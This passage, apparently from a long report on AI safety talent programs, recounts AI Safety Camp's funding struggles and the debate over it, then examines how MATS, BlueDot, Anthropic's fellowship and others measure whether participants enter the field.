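Marius Hobbhahn, who had taken part in 2021–22 and later co-founded Apollo Research, thought the camp had less impact than MATS but was about 50 times cheaper. Linsefors took this to mean cost per participant, which was $600 to $3,000 at the camp. Hobbhahn also thought a part-time online program suited people who wanted to test whether they liked the work before quitting a job for it.

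The organisers had a second figure, from an assessment they had commissioned from Arb Research, a consultancy. It put the cost of each new AI safety researcher at $12,000 to $30,000. Linsefors published the calculation:

cost per new researcher = yearly cost ÷ (participants × share who become researchers).

Arb assumed 100 participants a year, a yearly cost of $60,000 to $300,000, and a share of 5 to 10%. At the lower cost and lower share, this gives

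$60,000 ÷ (100 × 0.05) = $12,000.

At the higher cost and higher share, the result is $30,000, but these are the two middle cases. The best combination gives $6,000 and the worst $60,000, so the assumptions allow a much wider range than the one in the appeal.

They also don't support a 50-fold advantage over MATS in producing researchers. If every MATS fellow became a researcher, each would cost $50,000 by Linsefors's guess, which is within the camp's full range. The camp was probably still cheaper by this measure, since some MATS fellows don't become researchers and others are researchers already. But part of the saving came from Ellen and Linsefors running the largest camp yet without pay, which a program can't count on every year.

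Linsefors also argued that the camp reached people whom selective programs missed. MATS drew on a small group of well-known mentors, whereas anyone with a reasonable plan could apply to lead a camp project. She thought the leads made up for much of their inexperience by taking an active part in the research. She argued that anyone who considered programs like MATS sufficient had to assume that only the most talented people matter and that MATS never turns any of them away. Some camp participants had later got into MATS, which is at least evidence against the second assumption.

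The camp also wanted to stay independent of funders. Ellen had heard that another organisation had to choose research topics Open Philanthropy's staff liked, and said that he and Linsefors weren't willing to do that. His account of the other organisation was hearsay, and the camp had made only one brief application to Open Philanthropy. Ellen thought the funder's grant programs didn't suit the camp, and that his public criticism of it for supporting AI companies hadn't helped.

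### Had the camp got worse?

The most popular reply to the appeal on the EA Forum came from Thomas Kwa, who thought there was more than a 30% chance that funders had a good reason to refuse. Kwa had heard from colleagues that the camp used to be good, but saw little sign that it still was. It now competed with MATS and Astra for participants. Of the papers it listed, only two dated from 2022 or later, and neither had appeared at a top conference.

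Kwa's other doubt was about Ellen, who believes that AI more capable than people can never be kept safe and had been sharing another writer's essays arguing this. Kwa was 90% sure the essays were crankery. He said he wasn't attacking Ellen's character, but worried that Ellen couldn't tell such work from good research.

Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, gave more specific reasons. The fund had supported earlier camps, and he felt good about those grants. For the 2023 camp, he looked at each proposed project and its leads. He thought the leads were markedly worse than in previous years and was excited about only a small fraction of the teams. He considered funding just those teams, but then recommended against any grant. He didn't think the camp's earlier successes were strong evidence of how it would do in the future, because it now depended so heavily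 on its project leads.

Peter Barnett, who had taken part in 2021, liked or accepted all the projects in Linsefors's half of the camp. He worried about Ellen's half, where three of the four projects involved communication, politics or advocacy. He feared that these projects could make people in AI safety look careless or uninformed if done badly, and that newcomers might not realise how unusual Ellen's views were in the field. He still thought the camp was probably good overall.

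The evidence from papers is weaker than Kwa suggested. A former participant pointed out that the list had only eight papers. Six came from the four years to 2021 and two from the next two years, a drop from 1.5 a year to one. Linsefors added that most of the camp's value lay in what participants learned, and that many had since published elsewhere.

The former participant was Lucius Bushnaq, who had also given the €5,000. He had started a project at the 2022 camp that continued at Apollo Research, and he doubted he would have entered the field otherwise. He said that camp was excellent even though Ellen had been promoting similar ideas during it. Linsefors explained that she and Ellen each chose the projects for their own half, and that most of the projects were in her half. She accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a believable way of reducing risk and no serious danger of doing harm,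 because she thought the solution to alignment might be something nobody had thought of yet.

Ellen admitted that he had posted some of the essays before they were ready, but defended their argument. He later led a project with FHI researcher Anders Sandberg to express it mathematically, funded by $305,000 in grants. So at least one established researcher and some funders thought the idea worth examining, though that doesn't show it's right.

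The replies changed some minds. In the LessWrong discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one reader who had found Kwa's criticism helpful decided that the comparison with MATS wasn't very useful, since a healthy field would have many introductory programs. Someone who had decided against backing the camp agreed that one can learn little about a project from a funder's refusal, because so few funders were left after FTX.

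But the replies didn't really answer Habryka, because he was judging the plans for new camps, while most of the praise came from people who had attended old ones. Bushnaq had looked only briefly at the latest projects, though he thought they were no worse on average than those of 2022. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) couldn't settle the matter either. Holton and Yagudin disclosed that the organisers had paid for the assessment. Yagudin had attended early camps, and the camp lists Arb among the organisations that grew out of it. Holton, the main evaluator, had no connection with the camp, but even Ellen advised readers to read the report with some scepticism.

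### Three more camps

Manifund's staff extended the appeal's deadline by two weeks, and by late April AI Safety Camp had just enough money to pay Ellen and Linsefors for one more camp. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* records that the camp ran from January to April 2025.

By then the organisers were already raising money for the next one. Ellen, in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, set out what each sum would buy:

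| Sum | What the camp could do |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | Support 10 projects, without a full camp |
| $40,000 | Run a camp with 25 projects and two organisers |
| $70,000 | Add a third organiser and run 35 projects |
| $300,000 | Pay stipends and run 40 projects |

Donors gave $45,115, enough to run a camp but not to pay a third organiser. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's individual advisers had given $30,000 over the previous year, but the fund made no main grant. It told the camp that it had about 100 projects to consider and that money was tighter since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding the rationalist community, the network around LessWrong and CFAR.

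Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, gave $1,000 and explained why he didn't give more. He couldn't understand why other donors weren't more enthusiastic. He disliked campaigns to stop or pause AI, which he found polarising, and thought that reaching AGI sooner might even be good. Linsefors's departure also concerned him. She replied that nothing was wrong with the camp, but that she tended to lose interest after running the same event a couple of times and then found it draining to continue. Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher, took charge of the technical projects.

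Habryka now gave Ellen as his main reason for not supporting the camp. He said he might otherwise have covered the shortfall himself, and thought it would be slightly good if the camp closed and someone else started something similar. He had heard several people hesitate to take part because of Ellen. Linsefors said she would not have rejected any project that Ellen had accepted, and doubted that many people stayed away. The camp had received 405 applications for its tenth run, 65% more than the year before, which rules out a general boycott. But the people Habryka had in mind were well informed about the field, and the camp could have been losing them even as total applications rose.

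The eleventh camp ran online from January to April 2026, as scheduled in *AI Safety Camp 11*. In an appeal before it began, AI Safety Camp told donors that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match donations up to $110,000. The first $20,000 appears to have come from three donors, since the camp reported $15,000 from two people and $5,000 from a third.

The two people who gave $15,000 wanted it to support projects on stopping or pausing AI. The camp had hosted about five such projects in each of the previous two years, roughly a sixth of the total. For 2026 it had ten, about a third of the total, alongside 19 that Kralisch had chosen from 31 technical proposals. Donors who liked the part of the program that Barnett and Chen distrusted were helping to keep the whole camp going. This may also have made it harder to win back the funders who had left.

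For the twelfth camp, the organisers partly addressed their critics' concerns. Chris Leong, a grateful former participant and project lead, had suggested that they filter projects more, because newcomers can't easily judge which research is worth doing. In Manifund's *12th edition of AI Safety Camp*, the organisers promised to scrutinise each proposal's research assumptions more closely. They put the basic cost at up to $126,000, more than twice the cheapest budget of 2023. In early 2026, Ellen asked in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* for at least $20,000 by March 6 and hoped for $90,000, the amount the fund was still willing to match. Nobody had offered any money with 41 days to go.

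The camp evidently found enough money to continue. Larkin's calendar for November 2026 lists its applications for team members as open from the 13th to the 29th, almost three years after the organisers warned that there might never be another camp.

### Few funders, few organisers, few records

AI Safety Camp had hundreds of applicants in every year of its crisis, and FHI's scholars programme still had hundreds when it stopped. This demand didn't protect either program, because applicants don't pay. A handful of grantmakers fund most entry programs, and they know one another and read the same forums. Habryka was the main evaluator of the camp for both the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He may have been right about the camp, but an organiser who fails to convince one such evaluator can lose two possible funders.

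Money also can't replace an organiser who no longer wants to run a program. Linsefors left in 2025 although she still believed in the program. Ellen argued for keeping the camp going partly because rebuilding it later would cost more. The cost of rebuilding depends on how much of a program is written down. Other people could run MLAB from its exercises within a couple of years, but the camp's organisers would have taken with them much of what they knew about choosing and advising project leads.

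Money probably looks like a more important cause of closure than it was, because programs that are short of it have to explain themselves in public. That is why the camp's budgets, donors and arguments are all on record. MIRI and Redwood didn't have to explain themselves and could stop announcing new dates. Other programs may have ended just as quietly because staff were tired, a vacancy had been filled or research plans had changed.

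## What evidence is there that programs changed careers?

Some of the best evidence for AI Safety Camp came from former participants when the camp was raising money. In a comment on *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, an Apollo Research employee credited the camp with getting them into the field and counted five other camp alumni at Apollo. A testimonial like this shows how a program can change a career but not how often that happens, because people who attended and then went back to their old jobs have little reason to write one.

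Several programs can also take credit for the same success. In Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo, which he co-founded, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". But he also credits early friends, personal grants, advice from people in the Bay Area and philanthropic funding. If Apollo needed all of these, the same could truthfully be said of each. The problem also arises with individuals, since 139 of the 647 people in a dataset of alumni from nine fellowships had attended more than one fellowship.

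By 2024 several organisations had gone beyond testimonials and begun to count what became of participants.

### Twenty redirected, 85 accelerated

In May 2024 BlueDot Impact published an analysis of the alignment course that its founders had run in 2022, while they were still at Effective Altruism Cambridge. They received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. By BlueDot's estimate, 18 of the 342 (5%) were working on AI safety when they got their offers, and 123 (36%, though BlueDot gives 37%) were doing so more or less full-time two years later.

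BlueDot's staff took the starting figure from application forms, which asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, experience in AI safety and career plans. They got the later figure by looking everyone up online and sending out a survey in January 2024. Looking people up avoids nonresponse, the worst problem with surveys, because someone who ignores an email usually still has a LinkedIn profile. But BlueDot didn't say how many people answered the survey or exactly what counted as working on AI safety.

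BlueDot then classified each of the 105 extra people as redirected, meaning they would otherwise have worked on something else, or accelerated, meaning they would have entered the field later. Twenty of them had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and either planned a different career or had no plans. BlueDot compared this with what they did next, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not be working on AI safety without the course. Its summary nevertheless counts all 20 as redirected. The other 85 had wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans to do so, and BlueDot counts them all as accelerated.

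The split therefore depends heavily on what people wrote on a form in early 2022. Someone without a plan might have found AI safety anyway, particularly after ChatGPT came out that November, and all 20 were already interested enough to apply for a course on it. But applicants had a reason to sound committed, so some of the 85 may have been less sure of their plans than they appeared, and the course may have influenced them more than BlueDot claims. It's also unlikely that the course helped all 85, since some probably would have started work just as soon without it.

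BlueDot doesn't estimate how much sooner the 85 started. The field gained about 42 years of work if the course saved each of them six months, but about seven years if it saved them one month. The cost per person is just as uncertain. At £440 per student, the course cost about £150,000, which is £1,400 for each of the 105 people or £7,500 for each of the 20.

BlueDot could have checked some of this by also looking up the 108 applicants who didn't get an offer. If 20% of them were working on AI safety by 2024, much of the rise from 5% would probably have happened without the course.

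### The MATS alumni who didn't reply

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78% working on alignment. Only one respondent in the published figures was working on making AI more capable.

The 78% includes people whose place in the field was far from secure. An independent researcher may have a generous grant or be living on savings while looking for a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful.

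The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 didn't reply. About 56 of the respondents were working on alignment. If r is the share of non-respondents who were doing the same, the share of all alumni is

(56 + 85r) / 157.

The share working on alignment would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were doing so and 90% if all of them were. Counting only jobs and internships, the range is 22% to 76%.

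Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure was probably below 78%. Generation, a charity that trains people for work in 17 countries, explains in *Why our job placement numbers just went down a bit on purpose* that graduates who haven't found a job are somewhat less likely to respond. If half of the MATS non-respondents were working on alignment, the overall share would be 63%.

In late 2026 MATS reported that 75% of its alumni from before that year were working in "AI alignment, transparency, and security", but did not say how it arrived at this figure. In 2024 it said it was separately researching where each alumnus ended up. If the 75% comes from that research, it is better evidence than the survey because it includes people who don't answer surveys. The 2024 share would also have been 75% if about 73% of the survey's non-respondents were working on alignment, nearly the same share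 as among respondents.

The later figure, 75%, covers nearly three times as many people and a wider range of work than the earlier 78%, so the two don't show a decline. Between them, MATS reported 80% for alumni from before 2025, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026). If the rate for those roughly 300 people were still 80%, the rate for 2025 alumni would be about 65%. Some of the 2025 alumni may have been finishing degrees.

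MATS ran another alumni survey in 2025, with 123 respondents, but it is weak evidence. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS, the results are an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to take part. The analysis also has a table that is hard to believe, with 94% of one cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies. This is possible only if nearly everyone worked somewhere that counts as both.

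### Over 40% got an offer from Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic reported that over 80% of the fellows in its previous cohorts had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. By autumn it was reporting that more than a third of past fellows had joined the company. The offer and hiring figures cover different cohorts, so the gap between them doesn't show how many fellows declined offers.

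An offer shows that Anthropic, after watching a fellow for months, thought they could do the work. But Anthropic's figure is a poor measure of entry into the field, because it leaves out fellows who go into AI safety at a government institute and includes those who join Anthropic to make its models run faster, which isn't safety work.

The share of participants who receive offers also depends on how many vacancies the host has. Redwood made offers to only 14% of the participants in its first bootcamp, but it was a much smaller employer than Anthropic, so the difference doesn't mean that Anthropic taught people three times as well.

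Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Programs have asked participants about the first condition, but Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programs, found none that had published anything on the second. The closest was the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases where an organisation hired someone it hadn't otherwise been considering. Programs can still save employers a lot of time by finding and testing candidates, even if they don't enlarge the field.

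### Would they have entered anyway?

BlueDot, MATS and Anthropic all choose people who are already interested and able. If such people would usually enter AI safety anyway, a program could report excellent results without having changed anyone's career. There are signs of this selection bias at MATS. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might have done instead, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% mentioned a job at a technology company that didn't work on alignment. These groups may overlap because scholars could choose several answers.

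MATS also asked its alumni directly about its effect. 78% (a separate figure from the earlier 78%) said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, though "possibly" is weak evidence of an effect. Only 24% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month. A few said that the program had set them back in some way, including one who afterward felt out of place in the field and was less involved in it.

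Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that its main goal is to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. Applicants who had a better option, such as a job offer, would presumably take it. This defence is reasonable, but it means the relevant evidence is how much time MATS saves people, and a count of how many now work in the field doesn't measure that.

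In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research tried harder to separate the program's effect from its selection of participants. It studied 101 people from three online camps. Twenty-one of them first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 8% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction.

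The evaluators also ran a survey, in which 4 of 24 respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the share is 4 of 249, or 1.6%. They settled on 5 to 10%, the range used in the camp's cost estimates. The 20 people BlueDot redirected are a very similar share, 6%, of those it made offers to. The agreement may be a coincidence, because both figures depend on an evaluator's judgement about what people would otherwise have done. Still, both evaluations credited the program with changing the direction of well under half of the people who had newly entered the field.

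In 2023 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, where Bergal works, surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group and 20% named 80,000 Hours. MATS, Redwood's two programs combined, and the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course each got about 2%.

MATS had fewer than 100 alumni by early 2023, so it couldn't have ranked near the top. Bergal also warns that the sample was ad hoc and that respondents knew who was asking, which may have led them to name things Coefficient Giving funded. But the results fit a common pattern in the career stories Bergal collected. Someone becomes interested through friends, a book or a student group, and a program then helps them act on that interest. This suggests that programs mostly speed up career changes people already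 want to make, and seldom prompt new ones.

### The applicants who just missed

A program could learn more by comparing the people it barely admitted with the people it barely rejected. Both groups wanted to take part, and if their order near the cut-off is mostly luck, the main difference between them is that one group got in. The economics paper *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) uses this method to compare applicants on either side of test-score cut-offs at public universities in Texas. Those who just got in were 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree than those who just missed, and eventually earned 8% more.

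Suppose that 60% of a fellowship's last admitted applicants work in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 45% of those who just missed. The program's effect on these people would be about 15 percentage points, though it might advertise the 60%. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error would be roughly 14 points either way, just small enough to distinguish the effect from chance. With 30 in each, it would be about 25 points, which is too large. Most cohorts have too few people near the cut-off, so Thomas-Walters recommends combining data from several programs.

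Nobody seems to have published a comparison of program participants' careers with those of people who didn't take part. Thomas-Walters checked 17 programs, including MATS, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's fellowship, and found that none had any comparison group. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot, one of the best funded, said that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define these roles or explain how it calculated the figure.

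MATS already has much of what it would need to measure its effect on careers. It scores applicants, and its scores are far from perfect. According to *MATS fellow selection*, information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, one person admitted in 2026 describes being turned down by eight of nine MATS streams, as well as by the Astra Fellowship and OpenAI's fellowship.

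However, the score applicants needed to reach mentors would not be a useful cut-off. In summer 2026 about 600 applicants met it, but mentors ranked hardly any of those who only just did, so meeting it made almost no difference to their chance of an offer. It would be better to compare the last people to get one of the 120 offers with the 63 on the waiting list, leaving out any who later got a place.

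Some rejected applicants apply again, and others join a different fellowship. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and that mentors ranked 15% of them, compared with 6% of first-timers. Comparing accepted with rejected applicants would therefore measure the benefit of getting into MATS now instead of doing whatever rejected applicants do next, which may include MATS a year later. This would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not whether the program should exist.

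Someone who had selected participants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, raised another difficulty. They thought the best three people in a cohort often have more impact than all the rest, and that nobody who just missed a place would resemble those three. Someone else raised a similar concern, and Thomas-Walters replied that exceptional people are also the most likely to enter the field by another route, so a program may make more difference to applicants near the cut-off. None of the three offered data.

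Another commenter suggested that MATS could admit one cohort partly at random. Kidd objected that MATS's mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, and that with advanced AI perhaps only a few years away, the program can't risk choosing worse ones. But Thomas-Walters's proposal needs only old application records and public career information, so it wouldn't change who gets in. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times. Coefficient Giving hasn't published the results, so other people can't judge them. ML4Good published its own assessment in response to the audit, and said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

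### Does the field need more researchers?

A program can change many careers and still prepare people for jobs that are already easy to fill. In 2025 a critic argued that AI safety programs catered almost entirely to researchers, even though the field had worse shortages in other roles. The critic counted more than 20 full-time fellowships and knew of only three for other roles, none of which accepted more than 2% of applicants. According to the critic, people who might have been excellent at advocacy or running an organisation had to compete as researchers first, or concluded that research was the only way into the field. The critic had spent six months applying to fellowships without success, but reported that most of the people they consulted agreed.

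Some readers who hired people were less convinced. One said that a technical person can learn to manage, but a manager without technical understanding can't learn enough to decide which research matters. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed. If they are right, some research training is useful even for people who end up in other jobs.

Later evidence mostly supports the critic. Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, compared with perhaps several hundred in policy and governance. Operations and field-building posts could attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that even within research, organisations hired very few juniors because they lacked senior researchers to supervise them.

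The placement rates of 75% and 80% for MATS probably don't hold for fellowships in general. If 80% of the fellows in Żurek's estimate found work in AI safety, they would add between 1,600 and 2,000 people in one year to a field that had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. Some fellows attend two programs, others return to a degree, and the count of workers is probably too low, but most fellows still can't be moving straight into permanent jobs.

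Programs have begun to respond. MATS added a founding and field-building track in autumn 2026, alongside policy and governance, and ML4Good created a non-technical course on governance. Żurek entered through a field-building track at Astra, and couldn't imagine making the same move from outside the AI safety community without something similar. Bergal goes further than the critic, arguing that many of the people safety organisations are now hiring for research and policy would do more good by starting or joining organisations that bring others into the field. Bergal's job is to fund such organisations, so this isn't a neutral view, but it also means founders of new programs have somewhere to apply for money.

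It's too early to know where people from the newest tracks will work, and they may be harder to place than researchers. Employers are reluctant to let beginners handle payroll or hiring because a mistake there can damage a whole organisation, whereas a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time. Employers most want senior operations staff who also know the field well, and a fellowship of a few months can teach someone about AI safety but can't give them ten years' experience in operations.
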